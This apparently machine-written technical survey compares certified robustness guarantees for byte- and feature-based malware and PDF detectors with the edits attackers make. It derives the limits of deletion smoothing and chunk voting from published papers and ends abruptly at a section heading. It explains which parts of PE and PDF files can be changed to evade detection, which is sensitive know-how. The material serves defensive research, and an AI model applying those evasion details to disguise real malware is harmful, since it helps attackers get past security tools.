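# Certified robustness of malware and PDF detectors compared with the edits attackers make

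## Detectors, file formats and what a robustness certificate promises

Malware detectors classify files as malicious or benign. Many now learn to do this from large collections of labelled files instead of following rules that analysts write by hand, and can recognise malicious programs that were absent from their training data. But an attacker can often get a malicious file classified as benign by altering it slightly without affecting what it does. Researchers call this evasion, and some have responded by building detectors whose resistance to it they can partly prove. Such a proof, called a certificate, establishes that the verdict on a given file stays the same for every file in a stated set around it, typically all files that differ from it by at most some number of bytes. A certificate's practical value depends on how that set compares with the changes attackers make, which range from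 a few bytes in a header to a complete rewrite of the file.

### How a detector reads a file

Static detection classifies a file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and watches what it does. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) notes that dynamic analysis needs a specially prepared virtual machine and a lot of computing, and that some malware changes its behaviour when it detects that machine. Static analysis is quick and harmless, but *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that packing, which stores a program compressed or encrypted inside another program that restores it when run, can hide part of the content. Some certification methods require static detection. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), for example, classifies copies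 of a file with bytes deleted at random, and a program with missing bytes generally will not run.

Some static detectors read a file's raw bytes. The best-known is MalConv, a neural network from Raff and colleagues that takes in about two million bytes at once. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because a byte value of 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. It then applies 128 learned pattern filters to successive windows of 500 bytes, keeps each filter's strongest response regardless of where in the file it occurred, and computes a score from those 128 values. Discarding position suits a format whose parts can move around. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), it may also explain why MalConv is easy to evade, since injected bytes can outweigh the real program from any location.

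Newer byte networks differ in how much of a file they read and in their architecture. Of those compared in *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), two read only the first 512,000 bytes and one reads only the first 102,400. Bytes beyond the limit cannot affect the verdict, but an insertion near the front can push other content past it. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes how research has moved from convolutional networks like MalConv towards Transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

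Other detectors work from features, a fixed list of numbers that a program computes from the file. For executables, the usual choice is the EMBER feature set, named after a public malware dataset. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) expanded it from 2,381 numbers to 2,568. These numbers describe header fields, sections, imported functions, digital signatures, the presence of 76 informative strings or string patterns, and how often each byte value occurs. A standard classifier, often an ensemble of decision trees, then learns from these lists. Learning from computed features is an older idea than MalConv's approach, but a decision-tree model on EMBER features came first among 30 detectors in the EXE-Bench ranking, which combines accuracy, stability over time, resistance to attack and speed.

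Feature space is the set of all possible feature lists. Converting an image to numbers is easy to reverse, but Gimenez and colleagues stress that converting malware generally is not. An attacker who finds a feature list that the detector accepts as benign still has to build a working program with those features, and there may be no such program.

### Where a file can change without changing what it does

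Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file starts with a DOS header and a stub program, both left over from DOS, the operating system that came before Windows. The PE header and the optional header come next. The optional header, which programs require despite its name, tells Windows how to load the file. A section table then lists the name and location of each section. The sections follow the table and hold code, data and resources. Some files also have extra data after the last section, called the overlay.

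Several of these places can be changed without breaking the program. Demetrio and colleagues explain that modern Windows needs only two items from the DOS header, the letters "MZ" at the start and a four-byte pointer to the PE header. The header is 64 bytes long, so the other 58 can take any value. There is also room at the ends of sections. Each section must start at a multiple of a number called the file alignment, and Microsoft's documentation requires its size on disk to be a multiple of the same number, so padding fills the difference. With an alignment of 512 bytes, a section with 1,300 bytes of content occupies 1,536 and leaves 236 bytes of slack space. The overlay offers the most room because the Windows loader, which places the program in memory, ignores it.

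Edits to header bytes, slack space and the overlay leave the program itself in place. According to Raff and colleagues, almost any reordering of a file's contents also preserves its meaning, provided that the pointers in the headers still lead to the right places. Even functions within the code can swap positions if the addresses that refer to them are updated to match. Such reordering can move most of a program's bytes without changing its behavior.

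A PDF has a header, a body made of objects, a cross-reference table and a trailer. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe how viewing software starts from the trailer, which identifies a root object, and follows references from there to pages, fonts, scripts and everything else. According to the PDF Association's corrections to the PDF standard, the cross-reference table lists the byte offset of each object so that software can find it without reading the whole file. The references form a tree if you keep only the shortest path to each object. Branches directly under the root include /Pages, /Metadata and /OpenAction, which can hold a script that runs when someone opens the document.

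An author can add pages or metadata to a PDF without changing a script elsewhere in the tree. VeryPDF's *File Structure* describes the incremental update, which leaves the original bytes unchanged and appends new or changed objects, another cross-reference section and a new trailer to the end of the file. Many viewers are also less strict than the standard and decode an embedded script whose length field is missing. Chen and colleagues note that malware authors can delete this field to evade a classifier.

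Hidost, a PDF detector that researchers often use as a test case, draws its features from this tree. It checks whether the document contains each path on a fixed list, such as the one from the root through /OpenAction to a script, and records 1 if the path is present and 0 if it is absent. The list has 3,514 paths in the data of Chen and colleagues. Inserting any amount of material under /Pages can change at most 1,195 of those entries from 0 to 1. PDFrate, a detector built on counts and similar measurements, has no comparable limit, because an attacker can raise the page count without limit by inserting pages. Chen and colleagues chose Hidost features for their proofs for this reason.

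### Counting edits

A certificate that speaks of "small" changes needs a way to measure them. The usual measure for byte strings is edit distance (also Levenshtein distance), the least number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The older alternative, Hamming distance, compares two strings position by position and counts the places where they differ. Take the ten-byte string ABCDEFGHIJ, with one letter per byte:

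| Altered string | What changed | Edit distance | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDXFGHIJ | E became X | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| XABCDEFGHIJ | X inserted at the front | 1 | all 10, and an eleventh has no counterpart |
| XABCDEFGHI | X inserted at the front, J deleted | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The single insertion pushes every letter one place to the right, so A now stands where B used to be. Strictly, Hamming distance is not defined for the second row, because the strings have different lengths. The third row restores the length so that the comparison is fair. A proof that covers nine changed positions would not cover that string, but a proof that covers an edit distance of two would. Real attacks insert content as well as overwrite it, so Huang and colleagues built their certificates on edit distance, and Ponte and colleagues measure the attacker's budget in the same unit.

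Edit distance is still an imperfect measure of how much a program has changed. Moving a 10,000-byte function to another part of the file can take 10,000 deletions and 10,000 insertions, even though the program does the same thing as before. But a single substitution in the letters "MZ" stops Windows from running the file.

### What a certificate establishes

Write f for the detector, x for a file and N(x) for a set of files around x, its neighbourhood. A certificate for x is a proof that

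f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

The choice of N(x) reflects a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Huang and colleagues define N(x) as the set of all byte strings within edit distance r of x, and the certified radius of x as the largest r for which the certificate holds. Chen and colleagues instead use subtree distance, the number of branches directly under the root in which two PDFs differ.

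A certified radius applies to one file, so the same detector may have a radius of 200 bytes for one program and zero for another. The radius also depends on the method of proof, and a tighter proof could raise it without any change to the detector. Many published radii for byte-reading detectors come from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and takes a vote, so that a small edit can shift the vote only slightly. Because the copies are a random sample, these certificates hold only with high probability. Huang and colleagues set the confidence level at 95%, and their procedure abstains when the sample does not support a verdict at that level.

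A certificate guarantees that a detector's verdict will not change under any edit within the certified radius, but it does not guarantee that the verdict is correct. A malicious program that the detector wrongly calls benign can also have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy at radius r is therefore the share of test files that the detector classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a detector classifies four of five test files correctly, with radii of 20, 100, 150 and 300 bytes, and misclassifies the fifth, which has a radius of 200 bytes. Its certified accuracy at r = 128 bytes is 40%, because only the files with radii of 150 and 300 bytes count. Huang and colleagues compute certified accuracy over benign and malicious files together. Chen and colleagues report verified robust accuracy, which is the share of malicious test PDFs that the detector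 provably still classifies as malicious under every change a stated property allows.

An attack test gives weaker evidence than a certificate. The tester runs one or more known attacks against the detector and counts the files that still receive the right verdict, which Chen and colleagues call estimated robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that the detector is not robust for that file, but after a failed one, a stronger attack or more attempts might still succeed. Huang and colleagues recall that stronger attacks had broken six of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, months before the conference began. For a given set of allowed changes, certified accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on the detector's true robustness (up to the small sampling error), and an attack test gives an upper bound.

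Most neighbourhoods contain many files that no attacker would want. Huang and colleagues count more than 10^606 files within a radius of 128 bytes around a 10-kilobyte file, and these can include programs that crash or no longer do any harm. The same is true of PDF neighbourhoods. If an insertion adds a script to the tree but omits the entry that marks it as JavaScript, the script does nothing, yet the property that Chen and colleagues verify still requires the verdict "malicious". Within the set, then, the proof is stronger than security requires. Researchers accept this because nobody has a workable description of exactly the files that behave like the original. However, Chen and colleagues warn that a neighbourhood wide enough to include files that resemble benign documents can increase false alarms.

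The proof does not cover edits outside the set. A certified radius of 128 bytes does not guarantee the verdict after an edit of 129 bytes, or after the program is reordered or packed, which can amount to thousands of edits. Gimenez and colleagues see a basic mismatch between small limits and malware. A small limit makes sense in image recognition because an altered picture has to look right to a person, but the victim of malware never looks at its bytes, and a large change barely reduces the malware's usefulness to the attacker. Huang and colleagues defend the limit for attacks that proceed by repeated local edits, because the distance from the original grows roughly in step with the number of rounds and so approximates the attacker's effort. They also acknowledge that some attacks make millions of edits.

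The unit of a radius matters as much as its size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) certifies a detector over lists of 2,381 EMBER features rather than over files. The method makes 50 random copies of a list, blanking out some groups of features and adding noise to others, then derives a radius from the detector's votes on them. This radius does not translate directly into bytes. Appending a single byte to a program slightly changes the proportion of every byte value that occurs in it, and so can shift more than two hundred features at once. Extending the guarantee to files would require a separate proof of how far a given edit can move the features. For insertions under /Pages in a PDF, the ceiling of 1,195 entries provides that kind of bound.

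## The mathematical limits on certified byte and chunk budgets

The main certificates for detectors that read raw bytes come from two methods, deletion smoothing and chunk voting. Deletion smoothing is randomized smoothing in which the altered copies have bytes missing. Chunk voting cuts the file into fixed-size pieces, classifies each piece separately and takes the majority vote. In both methods, the ordinary detector that classifies the copies or pieces is called the base classifier. The proofs depend only on its votes, so each method gives its largest possible certificate when the base classifier is always right, and better training cannot raise that limit.

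### From shared bytes to a certified radius

RS-Del, the deletion-smoothing method of Huang and colleagues, removes each byte of a file x independently with probability p. Let m be the probability that the base classifier votes "malicious" on the resulting copy, and let v be the share of malicious votes required for a malicious verdict, normally 1/2. The proof must show that the malicious share is still at least v for every file x′ that an attacker could make from x within a given radius. Even a small radius contains too many files to check individually.

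The argument starts from the bytes that the two files, x and x′, share. A subsequence of a file is what remains after deleting some of its bytes and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of x and x′ is the longest string that can be made from either file by deleting bytes. For ABCDEFGHIJ and ABCDXFGHIJ, it is the nine letters ABCDFGHIJ. Below, n and n′ are the lengths of x and x′, and c is the length of their longest common subsequence.

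If a random copy of x contains only bytes from the common subsequence, the same string could have come from x′. The probability of keeping a particular set of k bytes is p^(n−k) · (1−p)^k starting from x and p^(n′−k) · (1−p)^k starting from x′. The second probability is p^(n′−n) times the first, whatever k is. The base classifier's vote is the same in both cases because its input is the same.

The next step is to find how many of the malicious votes on x must come from such copies. A copy contains only common bytes if the random deletions happen to remove all n − c of the others, which has probability p^(n−c). The remaining copies make up a share of 1 − p^(n−c), and in the worst case all of them voted "malicious". At least m − 1 + p^(n−c) of the vote must then come from copies with only common bytes. These votes carry over to x′, scaled by the ratio above. The proof counts every other copy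 of x′ as a vote for "benign", which gives

malicious share on x′ ≥ p^(n′−n) · (m − 1 + p^(n−c)).

This is Theorem 5 of the paper. To turn it into a radius, suppose the attacker makes s substitutions, i insertions and d deletions. The length changes by i − d, and at most s + d of the original bytes disappear, so the bound becomes p^(i−d) · (m − 1 + p^(s+d)). For a fixed total of r edits, this is smallest when all of them are substitutions, and it then equals m − 1 + p^r. The verdict is safe as long as that is at least v. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

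r = floor(log(1 + v − m) / log p).

With a unanimous vote (m = 1) and a threshold of one half, the radius is log(1/2) / log p, rounded down. The radius is 138 bytes at p = 99.5% and 692 bytes at p = 99.9%. The top row below matches the paper's upper bounds, and the other rows are new calculations from the same formula.

| Malicious share of votes, m | Radius at p = 99.5% | Radius at p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
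| 100% | 138 bytes | 692 bytes |
| 90% | 101 bytes | 510 bytes |
| 75% | 57 bytes | 287 bytes |
| 60% | 21 bytes | 105 bytes |

The ceiling follows from p^r, the chance that a random copy has lost every altered byte after r substitutions. Once that chance falls below one half, most copies contain at least one altered byte, and the votes on the original file give no information about how the base classifier will label those copies.

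Huang and colleagues call their bound loose, because the usual technique for finding the exact worst case is intractable for edit distance. But a better proof could not raise the ceiling for a unanimous vote, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose some byte value never occurs in x, and the base classifier votes "malicious" on every copy except those that contain this value, so its vote on x is unanimous. If an attacker changes 139 bytes to that value, a copy contains none of them with probability 0.995^139, or 49.8%, so the majority vote becomes benign. Any proof based only on the votes for x has to allow for a classifier like this.

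Randomized ablation, an older method that the paper uses as a baseline, replaces a fixed fraction of the bytes with a blank symbol and certifies only against substitutions. For the same fraction and vote share, its bound is never better than the one for deletion. A proof that used the structure of the base classifier could in principle give larger guarantees, but *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such approach, which limits how quickly a convolutional network's output can change, has given much smaller guarantees than smoothing.

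Sampling reduces the certified radius very little by comparison. A detector cannot compute m exactly, because the number of possible copies grows exponentially with the length of the file. Huang and colleagues classify 4,000 random copies and use a lower bound on m that holds with 95% confidence. If all 4,000 votes are malicious, that bound is about 0.99925. At p = 99.5%, this lowers the radius from 138 bytes to 137, so more samples could recover at most one byte. The median radius they report is also 137 bytes.

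### When the attacker only inserts

Many evasions add content and leave the original bytes alone. In that case the whole of x is a common subsequence, so c = n and Theorem 5 reduces to p^i · m, where i is the number of inserted bytes. The verdict is safe while p^i · m ≥ v, so the radius is

floor(log(v / m) / log p).

If the attacker can only insert bytes, the limit for a unanimous vote at p = 99.5% is again 138 bytes. At m = 90% it is 117 bytes, compared with 101 if the attacker can also substitute bytes. Assuming an insert-only attacker therefore helps the defender very little.

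The paper's table of radii lists this formula in the row labelled "del" because the table counts the edits that turn the attacked file back into the original, and undoing an insertion takes a deletion. The "ins" row therefore describes an attacker who only deletes. That attacker is much weaker, because every copy of the shortened file is also a possible copy of the original. The "ins" formula is log((1 − m) / (1 − v)) / log p, which grows without limit as m approaches 1. With 4,000 unanimous votes at p = 99.5% it gives about 1,300 bytes, so applying it to an attacker's insertions by mistake would overstate the guarantee roughly ninefold.

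Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) extend the method to text in *CERT-ED*. They compute the certificate for the text the classifier receives, which may have been attacked, and count edits in the other direction, from the original to the received text, so the row labels match the attacker's operations. The two conventions agree when all three kinds of edit are allowed, but differ when only insertions or only deletions are allowed.

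### What a larger radius leaves to classify

Raising p raises the ceiling, so it may seem that any radius is within reach. The price is the amount of the file that survives in each copy. Huang and colleagues do not calculate this, but it follows from their formula. A ceiling of R bytes requires p = 2^(−1/R), and each copy then keeps a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/R) of the file, which is very close to 0.693/R. For a file of 1,000,000 bytes, the averages are:

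| Ceiling on the radius, R | Bytes left in each copy |
|---|---|
| 138 | about 5,000 |
| 692 | about 1,000 |
| 17,200 | about 40 |
| 2,100,000 | about 0.3 |

The last two radii are the median sizes of two published attacks that the paper tests. Forty surviving bytes would lie about 25,000 positions apart in the original file, so a copy would almost never contain one complete machine instruction. MalConv, the base classifier in these experiments, reads bytes in windows of 500, and the researchers kept at least 500 bytes in every copy during training. The formula allows a unanimous correct vote on 40 scattered bytes, but it is hard to imagine a classifier that could achieve it.

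Even the formula is not useful at a radius of 2.1 million bytes, because about 72% of the copies of a 1,000,000-byte file would be empty. All empty copies are identical, so the base classifier must give them the same vote whether they came from malware or from a text editor. That vote would decide the verdict on every file of this length or shorter. The same happens whenever R is at least as large as the file, because at least half of the copies are then empty.

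Part of the limit comes from edit distance itself, so no method of proof can avoid it. A million edits can turn a 1,000,000-byte file into any other file of that length or less. If a malicious program of that size had a certified radius of a million edits, the detector would have to classify every benign program up to that size as malicious.

A fixed deletion probability also suits short files less well, because they have fewer bytes to spare. *AdaptDel* therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that each copy of a long input keeps roughly the same number of elements, k. The researchers tested this only on text. Applied to bytes, it would let the certified radius grow with the file. Substitutions do not change a file's length, however, so the earlier ceiling still applies to them at the deletion rate set for that length. For a file of n bytes, the ceiling is about 0.693 · n/k. At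 that ceiling, certifying substitutions in 1% of a file's bytes leaves about 69 bytes in each copy, whatever the file's size, and certifying 10% leaves about seven.

Together, the votes draw on more of the file than any single copy contains. With 1,000 copies at p = 99.9%, the expected coverage is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, although Huang and colleagues describe it as almost all of the file. But the base classifier judges each copy separately and cannot combine bytes from different copies, so wide coverage does not make up for copies that are individually uninformative.

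Deleting larger units also extends the radius. The paper tests a version that deletes whole machine instructions, using a disassembler to recover them from the bytes. The maximum radius at p = 99.5% is then 138 instructions, each of which may hold several bytes. But the certificate counts edits to the disassembler's output, so changing one byte can use up many edits if it makes the disassembler split the following bytes into different instructions.

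### Lowering the threshold for malicious files

The vote does not have to be a simple majority. Huang and colleagues let the two classes have different thresholds, so that a file might count as malicious when only 10% of its copies receive a malicious vote. If the threshold for "malicious" is v, the threshold for "benign" is 1 − v. With a unanimous vote, the ceilings are log v / log p for a malicious file and log(1 − v) / log p for a benign one. The paper gives these values for p = 99.5%:

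| Threshold for "malicious", v | Ceiling for malicious files | Ceiling for benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 25% | 276 bytes | 57 bytes |
| 10% | 459 bytes | 21 bytes |
| 5% | 597 bytes | 10 bytes |
| 1% | 918 bytes | 2 bytes |

Giving up the radius of benign files is reasonable, because attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. False alarms are a more serious problem. With v at 5%, a benign program triggers an alarm if the base classifier misclassifies one in twenty of its copies. To hold false alarms at 0.5%, the researchers had to readjust the base classifier's own threshold each time they changed v. A stricter threshold also reduces the number of malicious votes on real malware, which probably explains why the median radius for malicious files was only 582 bytes when v was 1%, compared with a maximum of 918.

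The certified budget grows only logarithmically as the threshold v falls, so each halving of v adds about 138 bytes at p = 99.5%. Reaching 17,200 bytes this way would require lowering v to about 4 × 10^−38 (calculated from the same formula). The detector would have to call a file malicious if just one in more than 10^37 copies received a malicious vote, and it could never sample that many copies.

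### Chunk voting and contiguous blocks

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that cuts a file into consecutive chunks of z bytes, classifies each chunk separately and returns the majority verdict, with ties counting as malicious. There are few enough chunks to classify all of them, so the detector needs no random copies and its certificate does not carry the 5% risk of error that comes with sampling. The method also benefits when edits fall close together, because rewriting a whole chunk can change only one vote, as can rewriting a single byte of it.

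A contiguous block of b bytes can touch at most

D = ceil(b / z) + 1

chunks, where the extra one allows for a block that starts partway through a chunk. If the attacker overwrites existing bytes, each of those D chunks can switch from a malicious vote to a benign one. Every switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin shrinks by two. The certificate for overwriting therefore requires at least 2D more malicious votes than benign ones. Inserted content adds new votes and leaves most of the old ones alone, and for this case the paper requires a margin of only D.

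As an example of the two theorems, a file of 500,000 bytes splits into 977 chunks of 512 bytes. If 90% of the chunks receive a malicious vote, the count is 879 to 98, a margin of 781. For overwriting, 2D can be at most 781, so D is at most 390 and the block can cover 389 chunks, or 199,168 bytes. For insertion, D can be 781, which allows a block of 780 chunks, or 399,360 bytes. Both budgets are more than a thousand times the 138 bytes of deletion smoothing.

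Certified byte and chunk budgets cannot grow much further. Even if every chunk votes "malicious", an attacker who overwrites just over half of the file controls most of the votes. An attacker who inserts as much content as the file already holds controls half of the votes and needs to change only one original chunk to win. The limits are about half the file for overwriting and the whole file for insertion, and a better base classifier cannot raise them. Gibert and colleagues report a certified accuracy of zero at exactly these two sizes.

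The margin the theorem requires for insertion is sometimes one vote too small. For example, a file might have five 512-byte chunks, four malicious and one benign, and an overlay that ends one byte short of a chunk boundary. If an attacker appends 1,024 bytes, D is 3, and the file's margin of 3 satisfies the theorem. But the first appended byte completes the last old chunk, which can switch from malicious to benign, and the other 1,023 bytes form two new benign chunks. The vote is then four to three for "benign". Gibert and colleagues count the changed chunk at the boundary as one vote, but a switched vote moves the margin by two. Requiring a margin of D + 1 fixes this and reduces the budget in the 500,000-byte example by 512 bytes.

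The rounding affects small files more. A 10,000-byte program has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. Overwriting two adjacent bytes can affect two of them, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify against overwriting a block of two or more bytes. With 512-byte chunks, the same program has 20 votes and a budget of up to 4,608 bytes. Smaller chunks give the base classifier less information, so choosing the chunk size involves a trade-off similar to choosing p in deletion smoothing.

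### Scattered edits

The large budgets apply to a single block. For several blocks, Gibert and colleagues add up the values of D, so the "+ 1" counts once per block. A one-byte edit has a D of 2. In the 500,000-byte example, K separate one-byte overwrites need a margin of 4K, so a margin of 781 is enough for only 195 of them, compared with 199,168 bytes when the overwritten bytes are adjacent.

This limit is low partly because the rule overcounts the chunks each edit can affect. A single byte lies in exactly one chunk, so a tighter rule would count one chunk per edit and certify 390 edits. That is still a tiny fraction of the budget for a block. The remaining gap is a weakness of the vote rather than the proof, because changing 391 bytes in 391 different malicious chunks could reverse enough votes to change the verdict.

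The next table compares the two methods on a 500,000-byte file when every vote is malicious. The chunk-voting entries are calculated from the published margins with 512-byte chunks.

| Edit | Deletion smoothing, p = 99.5% | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|
| One block overwritten | 138 bytes | 249,344 bytes |
| One block inserted between sections | 138 bytes | 499,712 bytes |
| Separate single bytes overwritten | 138 bytes | 244 bytes (488 with the tighter count) |
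| Bytes inserted inside a section | 138 bytes | no general guarantee |

For scattered changes, the certified budgets of the two methods are within the same order of magnitude. Attacks that replace instructions throughout a program's code make scattered changes, while attacks that append a block of benign content are the best case for chunk voting. A claim that a detector tolerates changes to half of a file is therefore incomplete without the number of separate places that may change.

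### Whether padding keeps the other chunks intact

The insertion theorem depends on the original content staying in the same chunks. A byte inserted near the front would normally shift later content across the chunk boundaries, so Gibert and colleagues pad the headers and each section with zero bytes to a multiple of the chunk size before they cut the file. A section that moves as a whole then produces the same chunks at its new location. According to their proof, this works if the attacker inserts content at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or in the overlay.

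That list does not include insertions inside a section. Suppose 400,000 of the 500,000 bytes belong to one code section, which fills 782 chunks. A byte inserted at the start of the section shifts the rest of its contents and can change all 782 votes, which would leave at most 195 malicious votes out of 977. The attacker has to correct the addresses that refer to the shifted code, as when swapping two functions, but the padding does not prevent the shift. Deletion smoothing counts the insertion as one edit, plus one for each byte of the corrected addresses.

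Adding a section also changes the chunks that contain the headers, because it adds an entry to the section table and updates the number of sections. The theorem does not count these chunks. If the headers fill two chunks, they can move the margin by four votes, which would reduce the insertion budget in the 90% example from 399,360 bytes to 397,312.

The padding step finds where each section begins and ends by reading headers that the attacker can rewrite. If a changed header entry moves a boundary, chunks can change even though nobody touched the bytes in them. Sections start at multiples of the file alignment, so when the alignment and the chunk size are both 512 bytes, a moved boundary still falls on a chunk boundary. With chunks of 1,024 to 4,096 bytes, which Gibert and colleagues also use, it can fall in the middle of an original chunk. Even the 512-byte case requires the padding step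 to interpret unusual headers exactly as Windows does. The proof takes the section boundaries as given, so if an attacker can rewrite the headers, the certificate's reliability depends on the code that reads them.

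## Certified budgets reported for executable detectors

The limits in the previous section assume a base classifier that is always right. On test files, deletion smoothing comes within a few bytes of its limit, but the detector misses more malware in exchange. Chunk voting certifies much larger edits, but only if they form a single block. Most published measurements for detectors that read raw bytes date from 2023 and 2024.

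### Deletion smoothing on two collections of programs

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv as the base classifier on two datasets. The first, Sleipnir2, combines malicious files from the public repository VirusShare with benign files from one Windows 7 virtual machine with more than 300 software packages installed. The second, VTFeed, is a two-week sample from 2020 of files passing through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. A VTFeed file counts as malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and as benign if none did, and the dataset excludes the rest. The test sets contain 13,904 and 27,832 files, about half of them malicious.

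On Sleipnir2 with a deletion probability of 99.5%, the median certified radius is 137 bytes, or 0.06% of the file. Accuracy is 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for MalConv without smoothing. Certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is about 91%. Raising the deletion probability to 99.9% increases the median radius to 688 bytes but lowers accuracy to 83.7%.

Overall accuracy understates how much more malware the smoothed detector misses, because the researchers held false alarms at 0.5% of benign files. They adjusted the base classifier's threshold on the test set itself, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. At that setting, ordinary MalConv misses 1.8% of the malware in Sleipnir2 and the smoothed detector misses 6.8%, nearly four times as much. The paper doesn't report the miss rate at 99.9% deletion, but the accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that the detector catches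 only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the malware.

The results on VTFeed are weaker. The median radius is 22 bytes at 92.1% accuracy and 68 bytes at 86.9%. Ordinary MalConv again reaches 98.9%, so accuracy at the larger radius is 12 points lower, although the paper's text gives the loss on VTFeed as at most 7. By the same calculation as before, the detector with the 68-byte radius detects only about three-quarters of the malware. VTFeed's terms of use kept the files off the researchers' computing cluster, and they did not test higher deletion probabilities on it, so there is no VTFeed result to compare with the 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes.

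Sleipnir2 may be the easier dataset because all its benign files come from one machine. Huang and colleagues suggest that detection could be easy on both datasets because some clues survive heavy deletion. For example, the length of a shortened copy still indicates roughly how long the original was. If the detector relies on such clues, its accuracy could fall on a collection where benign and malicious files have similar sizes and byte frequencies.

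To show that 128 bytes is a useful budget, the researchers ran YARA rules (patterns analysts write to recognise malware) on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker who changes those bytes can escape the rule but not a detector with a certified radius of 128 bytes for that file. However, the largest median radius the researchers report on VTFeed is 68 bytes.

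### Favouring malicious files and counting instructions

Lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict gives malicious files a larger radius. On Sleipnir2 at 99.5% deletion, a threshold of 5% raises their median radius from 137 to 578 bytes, while the median for benign files falls to 10. The malicious median is 582 bytes at a threshold of 1% and drops to 506 at 0.5%. The miss rate stays near 7% throughout, and the false alarm rate stays at 0.5%. A defender who cares only about evasion therefore gets roughly four times the radius with almost no further loss of accuracy.

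The version of RS-Del that deletes whole machine instructions treats each byte outside them, such as those in headers and data, as a separate unit. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius is 137 units and accuracy is 96.8%. At 99.9%, the median radius rises to 689 units and accuracy falls to 86.1%. Neither radius converts to a fixed number of bytes, because instructions vary in length.

The gain in coverage may be small for a typical file. The median radius is 0.0589% of a file's units, compared with 0.0555% of its bytes in the ordinary version. If these medians describe similar files, a typical program has nearly as many units as bytes, so most of its units are single bytes. The larger units help mainly when an attacker rewrites code.

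### What certification costs

Certifying the VTFeed test set at 97% deletion took 500 hours of computing across all machines, or about 65 seconds per file. Ordinary MalConv classified the same files in four minutes. Certification is slow because each file needs 5,000 random copies, 1,000 to choose the verdict and 4,000 to bound the vote. On Sleipnir2 at 95% deletion, the byte version took 65 hours and the instruction version took 140.

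Much of this time comes from the implementation. For a one-megabyte file at 99% deletion, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, while MalConv classified them in 0.04 seconds on a graphics card. Huang and colleagues note that running the deletion step in parallel or on the graphics card could be faster. Speed still matters for deployment because many detectors would run on laptops without a graphics card, as Ponte and colleagues point out.

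A defender can also skip the certificate and use only the smoothed verdict, which needs fewer copies. The defender would then not know the file's radius, only how large the radius tends to be on similar files, based on the test-set figures.

### Chunk voting on small programs

Gibert and colleagues evaluated chunk voting on BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs collected between August 2019 and September 2020. They kept only files of at most one megabyte, which left 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious programs. They trained the detector on older files and tested it on the most recent ones. Chunk voting with MalConv and 512-byte chunks reached 96.06% accuracy, compared with 96.96% for ordinary MalConv.

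The researchers express each budget as a share of the file. These are the certified accuracies for a single block:

| Size of the block | Existing bytes overwritten | New bytes inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the file | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 30% | 80.46% | 91.57% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
| 80% | not reported | 65.08% |
| 90% | not reported | 43.06% |
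| 100% | not reported | 0% |

The two zeros are at the limits that majority voting imposes. The insertion figures may be slightly too high because the theorem behind them has gaps, and they cover only the insertion points that the proof permits.

A budget set as a percentage of file size allows few bytes when the file is small. A 10% budget is about 100,000 bytes for a one-megabyte program but 1,000 bytes for a 10,000-byte program. Gibert and colleagues do not report how file sizes are distributed, so their results give an upper limit in bytes but no median. An attacker who appends 100,000 bytes stays within the 10% budget only for the largest files in the test set.

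Chunk size also affects certified accuracy, especially for small files. Using 4,096-byte chunks lowers it from 93.49% to 89.77% for a 10% overwrite, and from 40.26% to 25.34% for a 45% overwrite. But the best size depends on the base classifier. MalConvGCT, a later version of MalConv, does better with 1,024-byte chunks than with 512-byte ones, reaching 87.50% for a 50% insertion.

Chunk voting takes much less computation than deletion smoothing because the votes that decide the verdict also provide the certificate. On an ordinary processor, chunk voting with MalConv took 0.054 seconds per file, compared with 0.013 seconds for MalConv alone. Chunk voting slowed the other two base classifiers more, by factors of roughly 10 and 12.

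Gibert and colleagues do not set a false-alarm rate. Their chunk-voting detector missed 3.2% of a sample of 500 malicious test files, and its overall error rate was 3.9%. If the test set has about as many benign files as malicious ones, the detector's false-alarm rate would be between 4% and 5%, nearly ten times the rate in the RS-Del experiments. A direct comparison of the two accuracies is therefore too favourable to chunk voting.

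Ponte and colleagues did not tune certifiable detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate in their benchmark, reasoning that changing the output might interfere with the certificate. The RS-Del experiments show that a developer can avoid this problem by adjusting the base classifier before any voting, because the proof then applies to the adjusted classifier. The same approach would work for chunk voting, but the certified accuracies would need to be remeasured.

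### Window ablation with a fixed number of windows

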